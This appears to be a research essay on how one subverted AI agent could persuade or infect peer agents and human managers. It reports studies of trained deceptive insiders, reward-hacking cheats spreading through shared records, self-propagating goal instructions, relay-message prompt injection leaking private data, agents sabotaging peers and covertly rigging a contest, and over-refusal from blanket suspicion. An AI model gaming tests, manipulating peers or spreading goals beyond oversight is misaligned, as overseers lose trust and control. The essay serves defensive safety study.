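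The two sets of results conflict less than the title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* suggests. Dhayalkar's measure of connection describes the whole network, regardless of which agent is at the hub, whereas Abedini and colleagues found that moving one attacker changed the outcome. Dhayalkar's language models were also much smaller than most of those Abedini and colleagues used. A stubborn agent seems more dangerous at the hub than at a leaf, at least in small groups. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over to an organization of thousands.

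### How large must a stubborn minority be?

Many decisions in an organization don't allow an intermediate opinion such as 0.36. For example, a team either treats a certain warning as serious or ignores it, and each member mostly wants to do what the others do. In opinion models of such conventions, a lone agent has a much worse chance of swaying the group.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyzes a version in which each member holds option A, option B, or both. At each step, a random speaker names an option it holds to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that option, it adds it. If the listener already holds it, the speaker and listener both drop the other option. Everyone starts with B except for a committed minority, who always say A and never change.

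A member who holds B switches to A only after hearing A twice in a row, because hearing B after the first A returns it to B. If 10% of members are committed to A, the chance that two consecutive messages both come from them is about 1 in 100. If one member in 1,000 is committed, the chance is about one in a million, and nearly every half-convinced listener hears B again before a second A. The majority therefore keeps undoing the minority's influence, whereas under DeGroot's rule each message has a lasting effect.

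The outcome depends on whether unyielding agents make up more than about 10% of the group. Above that threshold, the whole group switches to their opinion quickly, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of its size. Below it, the group still switches eventually by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of members, so a single agent would effectively never convert a large group.

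*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) looked for such a threshold in people. The study placed 194 volunteers in ten online groups and paid them when they and a randomly assigned partner gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, planted members began to promote a different one. When the planted members made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6% of the volunteers were using the new name at the end, compared with at least 72% when they made up between 25% and 31%. In one pair of groups, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had one more planted member.

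So one person could have almost no influence or a decisive one, depending on how many others were already committed. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal, and people with an emotional stake in the old convention might hold out longer.

Thresholds for language models vary far more. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with groups of 24 or 48 agents that had to agree on a letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and on which letter the group had settled on. The 2% figure was a single agent in a group of 48, and it was pushing the letter that such groups already tended toward. Groups running on another language model made this kind of switch with no committed agents.

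Larger groups don't remove this unevenness. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues found that thresholds settle at a fixed percentage of the population once it is big enough. For one pair of conventions, the threshold was 3% in one direction and more than 63% in the other.

Agents' positions in the network matter here too. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents using response patterns taken from four language models. In a network with a few very well-connected members, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held those positions, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used an earlier opinion model and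 found that talking more has a similar effect, with highly communicative activists needing about a tenth of the numbers that randomly chosen ones did.

In a laboratory running 5,000 instances, one instance is 0.02% of the population. Reaching even the 3% threshold for the best-connected positions would take 150 instances, and reaching a 10% threshold would take 500, so a single instance normally falls far short. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, the exceptions were conventions so weak that 1 to 32 agents out of 10,000 could overturn them. Chance or an honest mistake might well have overturned them too.

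There are two ways around this threshold. First, the relevant group may be much smaller than the laboratory, since most work happens in teams, and one agent in a team of five is 20%. (Flint and colleagues found that the threshold in small groups can vary a good deal from run to run.) Second, the agent can recruit others. Temporary converts don't count toward the threshold, and in the failed trials of Centola and colleagues all of them eventually went back to the old name. A converted AI agent that writes its new view into a memory file and rereads it every session may be harder to win back. A misaligned instance with permission to start other agents and write their instructions might be able to create supporters without persuading anyone.

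The names and letters in these games had no right answer, and the only goal was to match a partner. The games are therefore a fair model of how a team comes to share a reporting format or a habit of skipping a certain check. They fit poorly when agents dispute whether a program contains a security flaw, because an agent can run the program to find out.

### Traitors who lie but cannot persuade

A result from computer science is much more reassuring. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how a computer system can work when some of its parts send false and conflicting messages. They pictured generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if the total number of generals is at least 3f + 1, where f is the number of traitors.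 Four generals can therefore cope with one traitor, and 1,000 can cope with 333.

Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant tells the first that the order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. With a third lieutenant, each can pass on the order they received and follow the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports and only one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same reports and reach the same decision.

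In the Byzantine generals problem, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, provided nobody can forge signatures. An AI organization could sign its messages with little computation. This would stop one instance from forging another's approval, but it would not stop a correctly signed message from containing a false argument.

The bound does not settle how much one subverted instance could do, because the proof assumes that loyal generals "will all do what the algorithm says they should". In the proof, a traitor can lie to them about the orders but cannot change what they want to do. Lamport and colleagues add that, under majority voting, a few traitors can swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither choice could then be called bad. A persuasive traitor can create that division. Debate experiments measure how often language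 models give way to persuasive arguments, whereas the theorem assumes they never do. The guarantee holds for a group of four with one traitor, but if the traitor wins over another member, the group has two traitors and would need seven members for the guarantee to hold.

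## How far can one agent argue its peers into a wrong decision?

Researchers measure persuasion by giving a group of agents a question with a known answer, planting one agent that argues for a wrong answer, and counting how often the others adopt it. Language models often do, although the size of the effect varies widely with the planted agent's skill.

### One insider and three sound agents

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one insider into a group with three sound agents. The sound agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with about nine billion weights. The insider ran on a model less than half that size, which the researchers had trained to mislead.

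In one task, the four agents, one of them the insider, debated hard multiple-choice exam questions for three rounds, and the three sound agents then decided the answer by majority vote. Their final answers were right 69% of the time without the insider and 25% of the time with it. The insider had no vote, so it could lower their accuracy only by changing what they believed.

The other task was an agreement game. Each agent started at a random number between 0 and 20, and the sound agents succeeded if all three reached the same number within ten rounds. They succeeded in 46% of games without the insider and 14% with it. Much of this drop required no skill at arguing. A crude program that always declared the number farthest from the group's average cut agreement to 24%, a drop about two-thirds as large as the insider's.

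Skill mattered far more in the debate. When the researchers instructed the insider's model, before any training, to defend the same wrong answers, accuracy fell only from 69% to 61%. So a small model that turned against its peers without practice would lower the group's accuracy by 8 points, rather than the 44 points lost with the trained insider. This is only partly reassuring, because a misaligned instance of a leading model would start out with much better arguments than an untrained small one.

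The trained insider was also hard to spot. A separate AI monitor read the debates and identified the insider in 13% of them, compared with 59% for the most damaging earlier attack. In debates with no insider, the monitor accused an agent 20.5% of the time.

Before any discussion, the sound agents' model gave the same answer only 58% of the time when asked the same question twice. An agent that might have chosen a different answer anyway is easier to persuade. But this can't explain the whole result, because the insider also misled the group on questions it usually got right. On medical licensing questions, the sound agents scored 84% without the insider and 34% with it.

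Ju and colleagues tried three existing defenses that hide some messages from the sound agents. The first hides outlying answers, the second hides messages from agents less confident than the reader, and the third hides messages that a separate model scores below the reader's own. They then tried their own defense, adversarial training. They ran the insider against the sound agents and trained the agents' model to prefer the answers it had given in the same debates without an insider.

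| Defense | Agreement, no insider | Agreement, insider | Debate accuracy, no insider | Debate accuracy, insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 14% | 69% | 25% |
| Hide outlying answers | not tested | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| Hide less confident agents | 72% | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| Hide low-scoring messages | 25% | 14% | 68% | 37% |
| Adversarial training | not tested | not tested | 71% | 69% |

Adversarial training almost removed the effect in the debate, and it also worked against a persuader built by another research team. This is encouraging, but the insider had no chance to adapt to the retrained agents. Agents trained to stick to their answers may also ignore a colleague who is right. Their accuracy without an insider did not fall, which suggests that they could still learn from each other, but the experiment did not separately test one correct agent facing a mistaken majority.

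Larger groups gave little protection. With four to eight sound agents and 20 rounds of the agreement game, the insider cut agreement from between 44% and 56% to between 19% and 23%. Being one member in nine did about as much harm as being one in five. (The researchers did not run larger groups in the debate, where the votes of extra sound agents might count for more.)

The insider's position in the network made a large difference, as the opinion models predict. Agreement dropped from 24% to 2% when the insider was the hub of a star, but did not fall when the insider's only link was to a stubborn sound agent at the hub.

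The choice of model also mattered, but a larger model was not necessarily safer. Agreement fell from 96% to 21% in groups running on Qwen2.5-32B, and from 94% to 75% in groups running on the much smaller Gemma-3-12B.

### One decider with five advisers

In many organizations, one member listens to advice and then decides. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with AI agents. A "representative" agent read one opinion from each of five peers and gave a final answer. Up to five of the peers had hidden instructions to defend a wrong answer. The questions covered exam subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

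Most models resisted one or two bad advisers, but their accuracy collapsed at three, when the bad advisers became a majority. Gemma-3-12B, which had largely resisted the insider in the agreement game, fell below 10% accuracy when all five peers opposed it. Resistance depends on the task and on how many peers oppose the model, so an operator can't treat it as a fixed trait.

A lone bad adviser could gain influence by writing more. When it expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of the deciding model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell by about 10 percentage points on bias questions. The text of each question contained the correct answer, so the model could have caught the error by rereading it.

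More capable bad advisers also generally did more damage. Ko and colleagues gave the bad advisers larger or smaller models than the decider's, without telling the decider. They also tested different styles of argument, with three bad advisers at a time. Appeals to credibility or logic further reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on exam questions but had no additional effect on the weaker Qwen2.5-7B. A more capable decider can follow sophisticated arguments, so bad ones can mislead it.

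One bad adviser did much less harm here than the trained insider in the debate. Training probably explains part of the difference, since the untrained insider also had only a modest effect. The format may matter too. The five advisers never read each other's opinions, so a bad one could not persuade the other four. In a debate, an agent persuaded in the first round argues for the wrong answer in the second.

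### False claims without a liar

An honest agent can also mislead its group if it has read something false. A subverted instance could exploit this by planting a false document and letting an honest agent argue for its claims.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues gave a short false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the model that answered separately, with the same number having read the passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others when they would have outvoted it.

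When a sound agent disagreed with the misinformed agent, it adopted that agent's answer no more often than it adopted any other dissenter's. But the misinformed agent dissented far more often, so it had more chances to persuade the others. Its answer also prevailed more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). An organization could remove that advantage with very little effort by changing the order of speakers.

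There is some evidence that true claims spread better than false ones. On common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one of three agents produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did only 25% to 28% of the damage of misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where one of the three models tested did not show it.

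Becker and colleagues also tested two simple defenses. When all three agents had read the false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped on only some tasks. A verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already committed to their answers.

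Discussion can make a group's decisions worse if every member sees the same misleading evidence. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) tested three different models, which debated cases that all three had answered correctly before the researchers added a misleading sentence. The researchers chose the cases so that, with that sentence included, the team's decision before the debate was wrong in half of them. Debate turned right decisions wrong five times as often as it corrected wrong ones, raising the error rate from 50% to 59.5%. This means that debate reversed roughly 24% of the right decisions and corrected roughly 5% of the wrong ones. Discussion among the other agents may therefore help, rather than hinder, a misaligned instance that can edit a shared document.

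The length of a debate may be a useful warning sign. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups that agreed after one round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that took longer. Hard questions take longer, so the extra rounds may not cause the errors, but an operator could still send long debates to a person.

### Persuasion across a network

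Most of these groups had fewer than ten members. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated networks of 18 to 42 agents that read, repost and comment on each other's messages. The agents ran on four models from OpenAI and Google. The agent with the most followers argued for a policy over ten rounds.

In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of the other agents moved at least a tenth of the scale toward the persuader's position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. When the researchers added a second persuader on the opposite side, views ended up close to those the model expressed with no discussion.

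The persuader may not have caused all of this movement. In the runs with a single persuader, agents that saw more of its messages did not reliably move further. The researchers also assigned each agent's starting view according to its place in the network, and some agents may have drifted away from a view that the model was unlikely to produce on its own.

A finding about detection seems more solid. After every round, the researchers asked each agent for its view in a separate question, and could compare the answer with the agent's messages. Only 0.18% of messages stated a reversal of opinion, so someone who read only the messages would have missed most of these changes. An organization that wants to know whether one instance is swaying the others would have to ask them for their views regularly.

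### Agents that fight back

Agents with their own assignments can be very hard to persuade. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. They soon treated each other as saboteurs, shut down each other's work and locked each other out of accounts.

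The researchers ran this test 120 times for each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. All the agents had legitimate instructions, so this was a conflict between sound instances, not an attack. The results still show that an agent may keep to its task even when a peer wants something else.

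The truces carry a different risk, because one agent can exploit its peers' willingness to compromise. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest, which was surely better than hours of sabotage. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust, and its private reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set. Nobody had instructed the Rust agent to manipulate its peers.

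Anthropic also tested how well its models judge whom to trust. In one test, an agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

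Together these tests show why it is hard to train agents to resist persuasion. Agents that routinely dismiss a lone dissenter will be safer from a liar, but they will also dismiss a colleague who has found a real problem. And a subverted instance that holds a decisive fact may not need to argue at all, because it can withhold the fact and let the group make a mistake.

### How well the results carry over

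Most of these experiments used small or old models. The debate insider faced agents with nine billion parameters, and the models in the adviser study are about two years behind those that leading laboratories use in December 2026. Anthropic's scout test suggests that newer models are harder to fool. But the insider would improve too, and Ko and colleagues found that more capable advisers did more damage. None of these studies tests a trained persuader against the best current models in a debate, so we can't tell from them whether newer models would help the insider or its peers more.

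The exchanges were also short, from a single reading to a few dozen rounds. An instance that works in a team for weeks has more chances to persuade its colleagues, but they also have more chances to notice that its claims are false.

The debating agents' lack of tools probably matters more. They could not run a program, search for a source or repeat a calculation, any of which can expose a false claim. Checking is much harder when agents disagree about which experiment deserves a month of computing time, so I expect persuasion to matter most in such decisions.

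Researchers instructed or trained nearly all the planted agents to mislead. The experiments therefore estimate how much harm a subverted instance can do once it is in place, but not how often one would arise or choose to persuade its peers.

### Persuading the people in charge

People still make the most important decisions at AI laboratories, so a subverted instance may have to win over a manager as well as its peers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) name the persuasion of human auditors as a risk. They ran almost 19,000 text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change a participant's mind.

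Elite competitive debaters, with preparation time and cash prizes, raised agreement with British policy proposals by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could donate to a charity from a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence, and an AI increased them by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. Long arguments have a similar effect on AI deciders. A strict length limit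 on requests for approval might therefore protect both human managers and AI reviewers, though nobody has tested it on either in a working organization.

The effects faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This decline is reassuring about public opinion but less so about management, since an approval takes effect when the manager gives it. However, the participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and a manager who knows the subject and must answer for the result may be harder to convince.

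Hidden persuasion changed people's views far less than open argument did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people received a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, their support for a specific proposal had shifted by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

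The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade people, since the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of those assigned to it. But this explains only part of the gap between the campaign and the open conversation. On a broader index of attitudes, the campaign's effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's views vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Even if the campaign affected only the 60% who encountered the topic, its effect on them was 0.057.

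A smaller test in the same study comes closer to a manager's situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favorable picture and others a balanced one. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A manager who asks an instance for a briefing also chooses the subject and expects an answer, so a subverted instance would not have to raise the subject itself. It could slant the briefing without openly arguing for anything, and a reviewer reading the log later might mistake the slant for an ordinary difference of judgment.

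## Can bad behaviour spread from one agent through a whole group?

An agent could influence many more colleagues than it can persuade itself if each one it won over went on to win over others. In contagion, a behavior or goal passes from agent to agent without further action by the first. Experiments have found three ways this can happen among language models. An agent may copy what a peer did, adopt a goal that a peer argues for and then argue for it in turn, or pick up a bias from text that seems unrelated to it.

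A filter that looks for harmful arguments might catch an agent urging others to adopt a dangerous goal, but it would miss bad behaviour that spreads through copied code, because the code contains no argument.

Bad behaviour spreads like an epidemic. It grows if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average, and dies out if each passes it to fewer. If an agent passes it to half of the peers it talks to, it has to talk to more than two for the behaviour to keep spreading.

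### Copying a cheat

The largest study of copying is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions registered in advance, on about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

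Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents running on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, into teams of 4 or 16. Each team shared a record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

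That gap probably overstates what one cheat can do. Teams in which someone cheated early may simply have had problems on which cheating is easy. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison, because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

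Measured as a difference, the effect of a single accepted cheat was 52 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77 with GPT-4.1 and 41 with GPT-5.6 Terra. These are still very large for one entry in a file.

GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting rate of cheating seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. An operator could easily write that sentence just to describe the system, without meaning to approve anything.

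In one experiment, the cheating agent's teammates cheated about as often when it didn't endorse the cheat in the team chat (54 of 84) as when it did (53 of 84).

The example may have been enough for two reasons. An accepted cheat may work as permission, since it shows what the system tolerates. It may also supply a method, since every honest program had failed and the cheat passed. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it, so permission is probably not the whole explanation. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%.

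Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record where other agents could read them, and 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated themselves. It is hard to say how much of this the rejected cheats caused, because a third of agents had cheated with an empty record in the first team experiment. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the rejected entries would stop the spread.

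### How far and how long a cheat spreads

The habit carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%. Most of the habit was therefore in the agent's context, and ending the session removed it. This is good evidence for restarting agents often, at least when nobody has written the cheat into their notes as advice.

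To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw its six neighbors' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code, and none of the code was labeled as accepted. On the first problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% (about 57 agents) in three rounds, although only six agents could see the planted cheater's code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

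Some of the 57 would have cheated without the planted agent's example. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. The result also depended heavily on the problem. On the other one Vaid used in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a rare cheat should grow and when it should fade. They consider agents that learn from programs their predecessors submitted, where every shared program has passed the tests, honestly or not. The share of cheats among those programs is multiplied in each round by

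R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of programs each agent reads, θ is the chance that it copies the cheat when exactly one of them contains it, and u is its chance of passing when none does. If cheats make up a small share x of the programs, an agent has a chance of about kx of reading one, and so a chance of about kxθ of producing another. Honest programs pass at a rate of about u, so the new share of cheats is about kθx/u.

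As an invented example, suppose each agent reads five programs and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. If the agents can solve 80% of the problems honestly, R is 0.63 and the cheat fades. If they can solve only 25%, R is 2 and the cheat's share doubles each round while it is still rare. The experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this pattern. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheat, but on hard tasks it often survived after the agent that introduced it had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one cheat became more common along the chain as agents added increasingly persuasive comments to justify it.

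This is bad news for research laboratories, which give agents many problems that they can't yet solve.

### Which models copy, and which warnings work

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and each time it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied it at least some of the time. But Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with other model versions and other cheats. They trained small open models until they learned to make failing programs appear to pass, then showed ten of the resulting programs to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated on 85% of new tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77%, Claude Opus 5 on 17% and GPT-5.5 on less than 1%.

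GPT-5.5 was less resistant than that figure suggests. When its first attempt failed and it could retry after reading the error report, it cheated in 25% of cases. An operator would be unwise to choose a model based on either ranking.

Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came in time. In Vaid's teams, where the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced that number to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

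Once the system had accepted the cheat, the same kind of warning was much less effective. In one comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 20% when it didn't. The warning also had to be in the chat to work. When an honest agent put a note above its own code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

### Adopting a goal and passing it on

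A way of cheating can spread through a shared file without any agent trying to spread it, but a goal usually needs agents to promote it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to recruit others.

The first experiments used teams of six coding agents. One agent on each team had instructions to believe in an idea and spread it, and it could only send messages. To find effective instructions, the researchers had another language model rewrite them over several generations, keeping the versions that converted the most agents. A teammate counted as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

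Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign and spread on nearly every model tested. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually wrote software to translate whale calls. The harmful ideas, that one country should dominate or that AI systems should, spread less well. Some agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted AI supremacy, but none running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did.

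Agents that adopted the idea rarely did anything seriously harmful. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash probed the cloud system that hosted them in 1 of 20 runs. More often, they left files meant to help the idea persist, or discussed converting or isolating colleagues who had not joined.

Adoption fell sharply when the first agent could message only one colleague, who could then reach the others. But the researchers had selected these instructions in teams where the first agent could reach everyone, and instructions selected for longer routes did much better. Limiting who talks to whom may therefore protect an organization less than the initial drop suggests.

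The researchers tested those longer routes in chains. Two agents exchanged messages, then both lost their context and kept only the files they had written. A converted agent then met a fresh one. Besides ideas, the researchers tried to spread four actions, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Agents that copied the instructions into a file that loads at the start of every session converted the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved them elsewhere succeeded 17% of the time, and usually failed because they never brought the subject up. The instructions would keep spreading if each agent in the first group met about two others, or each agent in the second group met about six. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow this type of contagion considerably.

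Ideas often changed as they spread. For example, a claim about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. A misaligned instance that started such a chain might therefore influence many agents without achieving much of what it wanted. Instructions to copy the text word for word reduced this drift, but they also made the messages look more like a computer worm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the pattern, deleted the instructions and warned its partner.

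The most effective defense Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, which also took the least effort, was to add a paragraph to agents' standing instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas. Infection almost stopped. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to evolve new instructions to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the idea from its files. The idea also spread less among agents with work to do than among idle ones, mostly because an infected agent became absorbed in its task and didn't pass the idea on.

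Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but limited for now. Instructions that spread a particular goal take effort to find and may not work on another model. Attackers also don't need them against most current teams of coding agents, because the agents share a machine that an attacker can reach by controlling any one of them. This will change as companies separate their agents' permissions. If only one agent can approve a release, and only two others can message it, an attacker may be able to reach it only by spreading a goal from agent to agent.

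### A live network, and the cost of suspicion

Agents can also pass on an instruction without adopting any belief. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting and trading for weeks. The testers sent one agent a message framed as a relay game. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data, chose another agent and forwarded the instructions. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

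In another test, an agent the testers had manipulated accused a colleague of suspicious behaviour. The testers prompted a few others to support the post, which drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented evidence of their own. But the manipulated agent wrote 108 of the comments itself, so the total is weaker evidence of contagion than it first appears.

Good behaviour also spread on the platform. One agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. These are single cases without a control group, and the agents ran on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation. The cases show that behaviour can spread among agents with long histories and established roles, but not how often it does.

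Telling every agent to be suspicious can reduce the harm from a malicious instruction, but it can also make agents refuse reasonable requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction. The agents reworded the instruction and passed it along, and 23% of runs ended in an explosion. General safety instructions cut this to about 12%, but the agents' acceptance of unusual but harmless requests fell from 87% to between 52% and 61%. With one version of GPT-4o, acceptance fell from 92% to 17%.

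It worked better to give each agent a false memory of safely handling a malicious request. In the more effective version, the agent also remembered alerting its colleagues. Explosions then fell to 10% of runs, while acceptance of harmless requests stayed at about 88%. The models are old, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the warning that worked so well in *Mind Viruses*. Those tests counted infections, but a laboratory would also want to know how many legitimate requests the warned agents refused.

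### A bias with no visible message

When an agent copies another's cheat or urges a goal on other agents, it leaves something a reviewer can read. But in *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) spread a preference that none of the agents' messages mentioned.

Instructing a language model to love a certain number can make it more likely to name a certain animal as its favorite, and researchers don't fully understand why. To use this effect, Weckbecker and colleagues tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and picked the ten with the strongest link to each animal. They then arranged six agents in a line, told the first to favor one of these numbers and share its enthusiasm, and let each agent talk only to its neighbor. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent named the animal.

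With the numbers linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as a model that had held no conversation, and the sixth agent about three times as often. That model's rate must have been below 0.08%, because the single strongest number raised the first agent's rate 1,386-fold and a rate can't exceed 100%. The sixth agent therefore still named the lion rarely, in fewer than one answer in 400.

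Talking about randomly chosen numbers also made agents more likely to name the lion, but the sixth agent named it roughly twice as often when the numbers were linked to lions. Across ten animals, the most effective linked number had a statistically clear effect on the fourth agent for six animals and on the sixth agent for three. The bias persisted, but it weakened quickly and was not always detectable.

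The effect on honesty was smaller still. In a line of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers chosen to make the model more truthful with numbers chosen to make it less truthful. Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions differed by 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. Openly instructing the model to be misaligned lowered its accuracy from 79% to 63%. The paper's first subtitle included "Viral Misalignment". The version listed for the machine learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, has the subtitle "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which describes the results better.

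Passing on a hidden bias through conversation seems a poor way for one instance to redirect an organization. A reviewer might well notice agents praising a number for no reason, though nothing in the messages would point to lions. The links between numbers and animals also differ from model to model, so the bias should not carry over to agents that use a different model. Hidden traits may matter more when one model writes training data for another, because training, unlike conversation, changes a model's weights.

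### Why cheating spread when harmful ideologies did not

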